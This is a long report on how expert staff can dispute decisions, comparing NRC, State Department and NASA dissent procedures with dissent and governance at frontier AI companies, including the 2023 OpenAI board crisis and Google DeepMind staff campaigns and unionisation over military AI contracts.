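The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the State Department and NASA all have formal procedures that let expert staff dispute a decision even if it breaks no rule. The AI companies' published reporting policies hardly allow for this. The State Department's procedure mainly informs leaders of a disagreement, whereas the NRC and NASA also try to resolve it. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of such procedures by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which using one led to a change.

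### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has one dissent procedure for drafts and another for settled positions. Employees who helped to create or review a draft can file a non-concurrence, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, and the agency deals with the objection before it issues the document. Afterwards, they can raise the same objection as a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), which can challenge a technical, legal or policy position. Almost all employees can file a DPO, as can contractors. In the hypothetical border-agency case, the engineer who thinks the company should never work for border agencies could use a procedure like the DPO if the company had one.

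The NRC (2023) set out the steps for a DPO in a directive, with a target of 135 business days in total:

| Step | Target in business days | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | 10 | A programme manager checks that the objection concerns a settled position and the agency's mission |
| Informal talks | 10 | The programme manager brings the dissenter and the decision-maker together to look for an agreement |
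| Choosing a panel | 10 | The agency appoints a panel, normally of three experts, including one from a list the dissenter supplies |
| Panel report | 75 | The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, investigates them and makes recommendations |
| Decision | 30 | The head of the office that issued the disputed document replies in writing, with reasons |

The panel's chair normally comes from another office and can never be the dissenter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel only advises, and the head of the office whose position is in dispute makes the final decision. Under the 2023 directive, an employee who disagreed with the decision could appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency aimed to answer appeals within 77 business days. It keeps case files for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website.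 Dissenters can ask the agency to publish their file, but management decides whether to do so.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, an advocacy group's account, describes a differing professional opinion (DPO) about the Palo Verde nuclear plant. An employee named Pruett objected after the NRC let the plant operate for up to 62 days with one emergency diesel generator out of service. The review panel consisted of one of Pruett's nominees and three people chosen by management. The majority sided with management and the approval stood, but the panel also made 18 observations about how the agency had reached its decision. One was that the plant's owner had split its request in two, asking first for 21 days and then for 62, and that staff would need guidance if this became common.

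In mid-2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported to Congress that staff had filed 63 differing professional opinions since 2008, or fewer than four a year. Staff appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals were not worth the resources they took and said its new process would eliminate them, although an NRC review panel (2002) had recommended introducing them. The figures don't settle whether appeals are worthwhile, because one success in 25 could mean either that the original decisions were sound or that senior managers rarely overrule their subordinates. The possibility of an appeal may also lead office heads to write more careful replies, since a superior could read them.

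Both procedures still operate in 2026, but much faster. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, down from an average of 59, and a DPO in 11 to 21. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. The agency also rates each objection's significance for safety. Under the plan it sent to Congress, staff record objections of low significance and close them without further action, so a dissenter's chances depend heavily on who rates the objection.

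Filing a formal objection has been risky for NRC staff. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covered a survey of employees who had done so. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions. Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Few people file objections, so the sample was probably small, and those with grievances may have been more likely to respond. However, the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews.

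Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of NRC staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion (DPO). *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in 2018 the agency circulated a 100-page study of reprisals, written by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent procedures for years. The NRC now has a separate policy for handling complaints of retaliation.

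### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel dates from the Vietnam War. The first instructions, in November 1971, let diplomats submit dissent but didn't require anyone to act on it, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. The head of the Open Forum, an internal discussion group, objected. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on strategy, responsible for replying.

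US citizens who work for the State Department can use its Dissent Channel, but contractors, retired staff and foreign employees cannot (State Department, 1998). Messages must concern foreign policy rather than personnel or management. The Policy Planning Staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply, which staff cannot appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The department does not publish the messages, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they succeed. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public examples that messages may rarely affect policy.

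In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a Dissent Channel message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. A message with that many readers is very hard to keep confidential, and a draft leaked before they submitted it. The White House treated it as a public protest, and its press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers should "get with the program or they can go". The administration later replaced the ban twice after defeats in court, but there is no sign that the message influenced those changes.

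A smaller group of ten officers used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and later won an award for it, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The dismantling still went ahead. One of the winners told the journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed. IBTimes UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026) reported that Jeremy Lewin, who had been involved in the dismantling, was director of policy planning, the office that answers dissent messages, until late October 2026. Lewin may have had no part in the reply to the officers' message, but his appointment shows how easily that office can lose its independence.

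The channel still exists, and current State Department rules on public communications mention it. But new employees no longer hear about it in orientation, according to New York Times reporting summarised in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. AlterNet also cited a Politico report that staff at many posts are afraid to voice even basic policy disagreements.

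Another State Department rule would be easier for a company to copy. When offices disagree about a proposal and cannot resolve it informally, staff must set out the differences in a separate or joint memorandum. The memorandum goes to the senior official with the proposal, so the official sees the objection before deciding.

### NASA's formal dissent process

In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. According to NASA (2013), the accident investigation led the agency to protect dissenting opinions and create "technical authorities", specialists in engineering, safety or health who can challenge a project's managers without depending on them for approval.

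NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) makes the technical authorities responsible for guiding a dissent through the process. NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, require dissenters to have sound reasons, consider the issue important enough for higher management to decide, and specifically request a formal review. An objection that amounts to "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify.

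The two sides then write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management, whose decision goes into the project's records. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, as far as the NASA Administrator. NASA promises a "timely" decision but sets no deadline.

In June 2006, while NASA was still rebuilding its dissent procedures, its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials put their objections on record but did not fight the decision further. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight cannot show that Griffin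 judged the risk correctly. Unlike with Columbia, it was clear who had accepted the risk and why.

NASA's training slides mention many dissents that led to changes, but the agency does not appear to publish how many people file dissents or how often they succeed. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges that before some accidents, people had technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard. It therefore tells project managers to seek out dissent instead of waiting for it. NASA's project management handbook (2024) includes the formal dissent process, and there is no sign that the agency has dropped it since.

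### What an AI company could copy

A frontier AI company could start with a one-page dissent record based on the questions in the NRC's form. For the border contract, the engineer might fill it in like this:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | A two-year, $80 million contract with the border agency, which the chief executive hopes to sign on 30 June |
| The company's position | The model will only sort tips, and an officer will check each one |
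| The objection | Cheap sorting will lead the agency to investigate many more people, most of whom have done nothing wrong |
| Likely result if the company goes ahead | Officers will have too many tips to check them properly |
| Preferred alternative | Decline the contract, or sign for six months and count the mistaken investigations before renewing |
| Reply, due 26 June | The chief executive's decision, the reasons, and the name of whoever will carry out any follow-up |

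The record of objections should be in the file that the chief executive reads before signing. This is the easiest feature to copy, since it takes the engineer an hour and the chief executive a few minutes. It also works for decisions made as quickly as OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, which left no time for an NRC-style review but enough to attach a page of objections.

A reviewer from outside the team would help most with the researcher's finding that the model invents names. With the engineer's objection, a reviewer could at least make sure the summary given to the chief executive states it fairly. Staff can comment on the contract until 14 June, about 12 business days before the planned signature. That is enough time for the NRC's fastest reviews but not for its 21-day ones, so a company that wants thorough reviews has to consult staff earlier.

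Independent reviewers are harder to find at an AI company than at the NRC, which can appoint an engineer from another office who gains nothing if a plant gets its licence. Most of the people at an AI company who are qualified to review a model own shares in the company and may benefit from the launch. The company could bring in an outside expert for the most serious disputes, but that takes longer and exposes confidential information.

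Publishing the records would also be difficult for a company. The NRC is a public agency and has to consider releasing its files when someone requests them under freedom of information law. A company has to protect its customers' secrets, and a written warning could later be evidence in court that it knew about a danger, so its lawyers may advise staff to raise objections only in conversation. These concerns justify limiting who can read the records, but they don't justify keeping no records, because the danger exists whether or not anyone writes it down.

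An AI company adopting the NRC's dissent procedure would need to change two rules. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous differing professional opinions, although a manager can file one for an employee who wants to stay unnamed. A company whose staff fear retaliation should offer at least that option. NRC dissenters must also carry out any tasks that follow from the final decision. This is reasonable when the dispute is about a calculation, but it would be harsh on an engineer with a moral objection to border work. The company could move that engineer to another project.

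Appeals are the hardest feature to transfer to AI companies. At the NRC, an office head made the decision and the executive director could review it. At an AI company, the chief executive often makes the disputed decision, so an appeal has to go to the board.

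## Taking a concern to the board

Usually only a company's board can dismiss the chief executive, so staff may have nowhere else to take a concern about the chief executive's conduct. The best-documented case is from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman after senior staff gave directors evidence that he was misleading people. He returned as chief executive within five days.

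### What a board can do, and what it needs

Suppose the colleague who deleted the border agency's test results was following the chief executive's orders. A compliance officer would then have to investigate the person who runs the company. A director could hire an outside law firm, keep the inquiry from the chief executive for a few days, and ask the board to postpone the contract.

Most directors work part time and learn about the company largely from its chief executive. To judge a concern about the chief executive, they need another source, such as the original test results, and enough time to check it. Whatever its legal powers, the board may have to reverse its decision if most of the staff walk out or the main investor backs the chief executive.

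### What senior staff told OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's board then had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Much of what the public knows about their actions comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The outcome did not depend on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

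Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The outside directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. In October 2025, he testified that he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

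Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Futurism, Murati later testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. She had apparently also criticised Altman directly, because Sutskever alleged "subtle retaliation" in response to her feedback in one section of his memo.

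The directors had their own reasons to distrust what Altman told them. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the directors (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

### The dismissal and the return

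On Friday 17 November the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company, and Murati became interim chief executive.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the directors never explained the dismissal to him, and called the affair "amateur city" (The American Bazaar). Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra).

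The board's attempts to explain itself went badly. Sutskever said executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled the others being "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

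About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### The outside review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary contained no examples of Altman's conduct.

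The law firm WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it removed Sam Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. The new board declared full confidence in Altman and restored him to his board seat.

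The finding about safety is narrower than it sounds. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but part of their job was to oversee safety, and McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. If he misled Murati about a safety review, as she testified, that is a problem of both trust and safety.

The review may also have missed things. A commenter on the forum post *An OA update* had heard that the investigators did not offer witnesses confidentiality. If this second-hand claim is true, employees who expected to keep working for Altman had good reason to say little.

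### Real warnings or a poor process

In the board's favour, several people with direct knowledge described similar behaviour. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers, said no board should accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's side could prove those facts. Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

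The case against the board rests partly on Sutskever's own testimony. He had not spoken to several of the people his memo named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. One passage, about why Altman had left an earlier job, came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He had suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but didn't know whether they had. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

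The most awkward fact for the board is that Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. An employee who reports a problem with an executive may not be asking for that executive to be dismissed. The directors seem either not to have asked Murati what she wanted or to have gone ahead without her support.

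The board had reasons to hurry. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had waited until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. If one of the four directors who favoured removing him had changed sides, the board would have split three against three. At least at one point, Sutskever had also supported removing Toner over an article that he recalled as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. Altman might have heard about a long inquiry, and it might have ended before it produced any findings.

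These readings are compatible, because the warnings may have been largely true and the directors may still have checked too few of them before acting. Secrecy explains why they did not interview twenty people, but not why they had so little to tell staff on Friday afternoon. They may have wanted to protect Murati, although her testimony suggests she wanted a fuller explanation too.

In the border-agency case, a director could hire a lawyer on day 1 to copy the contract file before anyone can alter it. By day 4, the lawyer could interview the researcher and the colleague who deleted the results. On day 5, the board could put the chief executive on paid leave, present the allegation and hear the reply. It could decide on day 8, with written explanations ready for staff and the largest investor. Staff might still revolt at news of the leave, but a three-day wait for a finding is easier to accept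 than an unexplained dismissal.

### What the staff letter shows

The letter signed by 91% of the company's staff combined several questions, so a signature was not necessarily a vote of confidence in Altman. Some employees admired him and had joined to work with him, but an employee could also sign for reasons that had little to do with his honesty.

Money was one reason for OpenAI employees to sign the letter calling for Sam Altman's return. They expected to be able to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale probably wouldn't go ahead if the company collapsed. Others may have feared for their work, or been angry that the board had dismissed Altman as chief executive without telling them why. Signing also became safer than not signing, because colleagues could see the names and, once Altman's return looked likely, few people would have wanted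 to be missing from the list. The letter did not bind anyone to leave, and Microsoft had promised jobs to those who did.

A signature is weak evidence of the signer's view of Altman. Sutskever had argued for the dismissal days before he signed, and he testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Nobody has published evidence of how many others signed for similar reasons or under pressure.

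The letter is much better evidence of what staff would not accept. Nearly all of them preferred OpenAI with Altman to a serious risk of losing OpenAI. They had not seen Sutskever's memo, so we cannot tell how they would have responded to it. A secret ballot with separate questions on whether Altman should return and whether the directors should resign would have been more informative, though the board hardly had time to hold one.

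Staff at OpenAI have no formal veto, but that week they had one in practice. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, because they would have given up much less than usual by leaving. Hirschman's account suggests that people's objections can have more influence when they can easily leave, and that happened here. The majority of staff overrode a decision that had begun with complaints from two senior employees.

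### What OpenAI built afterwards

When OpenAI announced the review's findings, it also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In May 2024 it created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), initially to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI). Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's four directors, according to Fortune (2024), so an employee who took a safety concern about him to the committee would have been taking it to him as well.

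Altman left the committee that September, when it became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, has authority to delay a release. The company also promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This could give directors information that has not passed through the chief executive, depending on who picks the representatives and whether executives sit in.

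In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's powers by setting conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety matters, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all of its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI must also tell California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, which would make it harder to weaken the committee quietly after a dispute.

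The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, the nonprofit's chair and at least one other director must not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but still contrary to its charitable mission.

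Employees, however, have no guaranteed way to reach the committee. Under OpenAI's reporting policy, Compliance decides whether to escalate a safety concern to it. Staff can still write to directors, as researchers whom OpenAI dismissed have done, but the directors may not understand a technical warning. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

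### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each Risk Report they approve, along with their decision and the internal feedback on the report (Anthropic). Directors can therefore read staff objections that the executives rejected, though usually only after the decision.

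The board receives quarterly updates on suspected breaches, but the policy does not require anyone to send them to the Trust. It also gives employees no channel of their own to the trustees.

The Trust does have one power that could help a worried employee, which is to require an outside review of a Risk Report. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. An employee who had read the unredacted report and thought the published version hid an important weakness could tell a trustee, and the Trust could ask for a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so a model might already be on sale when their comments arrive. The company says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

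The directors have reason to take the Trust's questions seriously because it can replace a majority of them. Replacing directors over a single staff concern would be drastic, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the trustees would first need to know how employees and investors would react.

### Whether a board has changed a decision since

OpenAI's SSC is the clearest public example. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Days later, Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality. He has since testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay and met no pushback, which is evidence against Weissman's view. But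 the public doesn't know which products were involved or whether an employee's warning prompted either request.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is harder to credit to the board. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes no role for the committee. The committee may have been involved privately, or management may have stopped the release before the committee needed to.

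There appears to be no public case of Anthropic's board or its Trust changing a decision because of a staff concern, though successful interventions may stay confidential, and executives may drop a plan because they expect the directors to object. OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish how many times a year their directors delayed or changed a decision, and how many of those began with an employee's concern, without naming the product or the person.

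## Petitions, open letters and unions

Staff whose objections fail with a manager, a reporting channel or the board can still act together by petitioning the chief executive, publishing an open letter, or forming a union that the company has to negotiate with. Google staff have long run such campaigns, mostly over military work. They won a large one in 2018 but have won little on that subject since. In 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies campaigned together. Their employers have since adopted some of what they asked for, though staff and executives disagree about why.

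### Google and military work, 2018 to 2026

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and analyse objects in drone video. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Management resisted at first, then let the contract expire in March 2019. Google also published AI principles, in which it promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms.

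The petition led Google to leave Maven, but Palantir took over the work, and the US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war (Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*).

DeepMind's staff thought they had a stronger promise. When Google bought the lab in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a commitment that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. But the lab gradually lost its independence. An ethics board meant to govern its technology met only once, its leaders failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and Google merged it with another AI team in 2023. Google Cloud now includes DeepMind's models in the services it sells, and its customers include the governments and armed forces of Israel and the United States.

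In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent military use of it in future. At a town hall in June, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that Google Cloud's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its customers. By August, Google had met none of the demands, and one employee told TIME that staff had received "no meaningful response".

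The first half of Ibrahim's response was about what DeepMind would build, but the signatories were worried about what customers did with its models. The second half was weaker than it sounded. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* cites a report in The Intercept that Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, runs under "adjusted" terms instead of Google's standard ones. Google workers had also told TIME that the company can see little of what government customers do on its cloud, so it may be unable to enforce its terms. Ibrahim could have addressed each of the three demands and told staff which ones DeepMind had the power to grant.

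In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

Staff appealed to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, early in 2026. More than 100 DeepMind employees also signed an internal letter demanding that nobody use the lab's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting, The Next Web reported. Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, but his post did not commit Google to anything.

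On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai. About a third asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. The employees wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because it cannot see how people use its models on a network cut off from the internet. They also asked it to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and create a permanent ethics board that included employees (Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026)).

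Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, under the agreement, the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

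Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher said the company never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the contract, and that many colleagues still did not know about it.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. The shares of Google's workforce in the table are estimates based on those figures.

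| Campaign | Support | Demand | Management's reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000, or 5% of Google | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | Resisted, then published AI principles | Contract expired in March 2019 |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Nearly 200, or 5% of DeepMind | Investigate military customers, end their access, create an oversight body | Pointed to existing rules at a town hall | No demand met within three months |
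| Internal DeepMind letter, early 2026 | Over 100, or 2–3% of DeepMind at its 2024 size | No use of DeepMind's work for weapons or autonomous targeting | No public reply | Google signed the Pentagon deal in April |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | About 600, later 1,000, or 0.3–0.5% of Google | Refuse classified work, disclose contracts, create an ethics board with staff | "Proudly" works with the military | Google signed within days |
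| UK union bid, from May 2026 | 98% of one union's members at DeepMind | Union recognition, restored weapons pledge, ethics body, right to refuse work | Refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks | Staff had yet to vote on 1 December |

### Why the 2018 petition worked and the 2026 letter failed

Contract size only partly explains why Google gave up Maven in 2018. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, whereas The Next Web puts the market for classified AI in 2026 at tens of billions. But in October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the work required.

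Competition also explains less than it seems to. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would change little, but it could have argued much the same in 2018, when Palantir was willing to take over Maven. The bigger change was in how the Pentagon treated companies that refused. It had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Google had reason to fear the same. The similar deals also weakened the threat to resign, because an engineer who left Google over "any lawful purpose" would find that most of its rivals had agreed to the same phrase.

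Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for the loss of staff influence. A DeepMind researcher added that automation had made it harder to push back. These explanations probably apply to many of Google's engineers, but the company's leading AI researchers were more sought after in 2026 than in 2018. Employees told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that DeepMind fears losing staff so much that it has had no layoffs in years. Staff were slow to use this leverage. Two of the best-known resignations over Google's military work, by the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, came in October, almost six months after the deal (*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, IBTimes UK).

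Management was also better prepared this time. According to Laura Nolan, Google responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. It then dropped the weapons pledge more than a year before it signed the classified deal. It also kept quiet about the negotiations, so the April letter reached Pichai when the deal was almost done. The Maven petitioners had more time to collect signatures and attract press coverage, because the contract they wanted Google to cancel still had months to run.

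The 2024 DeepMind letter failed before Google dropped its weapons pledge and before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so a letter can fail without either of those events. The share of DeepMind staff who signed it was about the same as the share of Google staff who signed the Maven petition. But DeepMind's leaders no longer controlled the contracts. Google executives did, and the 200 signatories made up about 0.1% of Google's workforce.

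The number of signatures and the time available probably explain most of the difference. About one in 20 Google employees signed the Maven petition, while one in 300 had signed the April letter when Google made its deal. Management's secrecy helped keep that number down, because employees who had not heard of the letter could not sign it. Others may not have signed because they disagreed with it. Liguori told The Intercept that many colleagues accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Even 10,000 signatures might not have outweighed the threat of Google being treated like Anthropic.

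### Answering a petition

A petition shows how many people are willing to sign a particular text, which can combine several demands. Suppose 240 of the 2,000 employees at the company negotiating with the border agency sign a letter on 10 June. They ask the chief executive to refuse the contract, publish its terms and put two employees on a panel that reviews future government contracts. The chief executive could answer each demand separately by 20 June, ten days before the company plans to sign the contract, for example by refusing the first, agreeing to publish a summary of the terms, and accepting the panel for a trial year.

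The chief executive could also send all 2,000 employees an anonymous survey with separate questions. The survey might find that 10% of respondents oppose any work for border agencies and another 45% would accept the contract if officers had to check every tip. The company would then know that a clause requiring those checks could satisfy most of the objectors, which it could not have learned from the 240 signatures. A chief executive who intends to sign the contract regardless of the results should not hold the survey, because the consultation would be performative.

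### The union bid at DeepMind

By spring 2026, some DeepMind employees in London had given up on petitions. One software developer told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that questions at town halls got "non-answers" written by the communications team (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition jointly with another union, Unite. An employer that recognises a union has to negotiate with it as the representative of a defined group of workers. Only union members voted, so the 98% doesn't measure support among DeepMind staff as a whole. Google pointed out that its other DeepMind employees had not had a vote (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military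 AI contracts*).

The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli armed forces from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that they hoped for a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026)). The offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, according to Reuters. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

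As of 1 December 2026, the ballot had still not taken place. Steinhorn reported that about 1,200 London employees would vote "soon" and that a simple majority of those voting would be enough. Until April 2026, a union that won a statutory ballot also needed the support of at least 40% of the whole group, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). If 700 of the 1,200 vote, the unions now need 351 votes instead of the 480 required under the old rule.

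Winning the ballot might not give staff any say over military contracts. The statutory procedure covers bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, according to guidance from the Central Arbitration Committee. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside it. Employees told Steinhorn that Google's lawyers take the same position. Google could agree to negotiate on other matters, and a right to refuse certain projects would cost it less than cancelling a contract. Even if it won the legal argument, it could still face an organised workforce with its own officials and ways of communicating.

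Staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work that significantly improves Gemini. There is no public sign that one has taken place. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working, which she called a personal sick-out. She helped organise the union before she resigned, and told The Intercept that staff "should have gone on strike this year".

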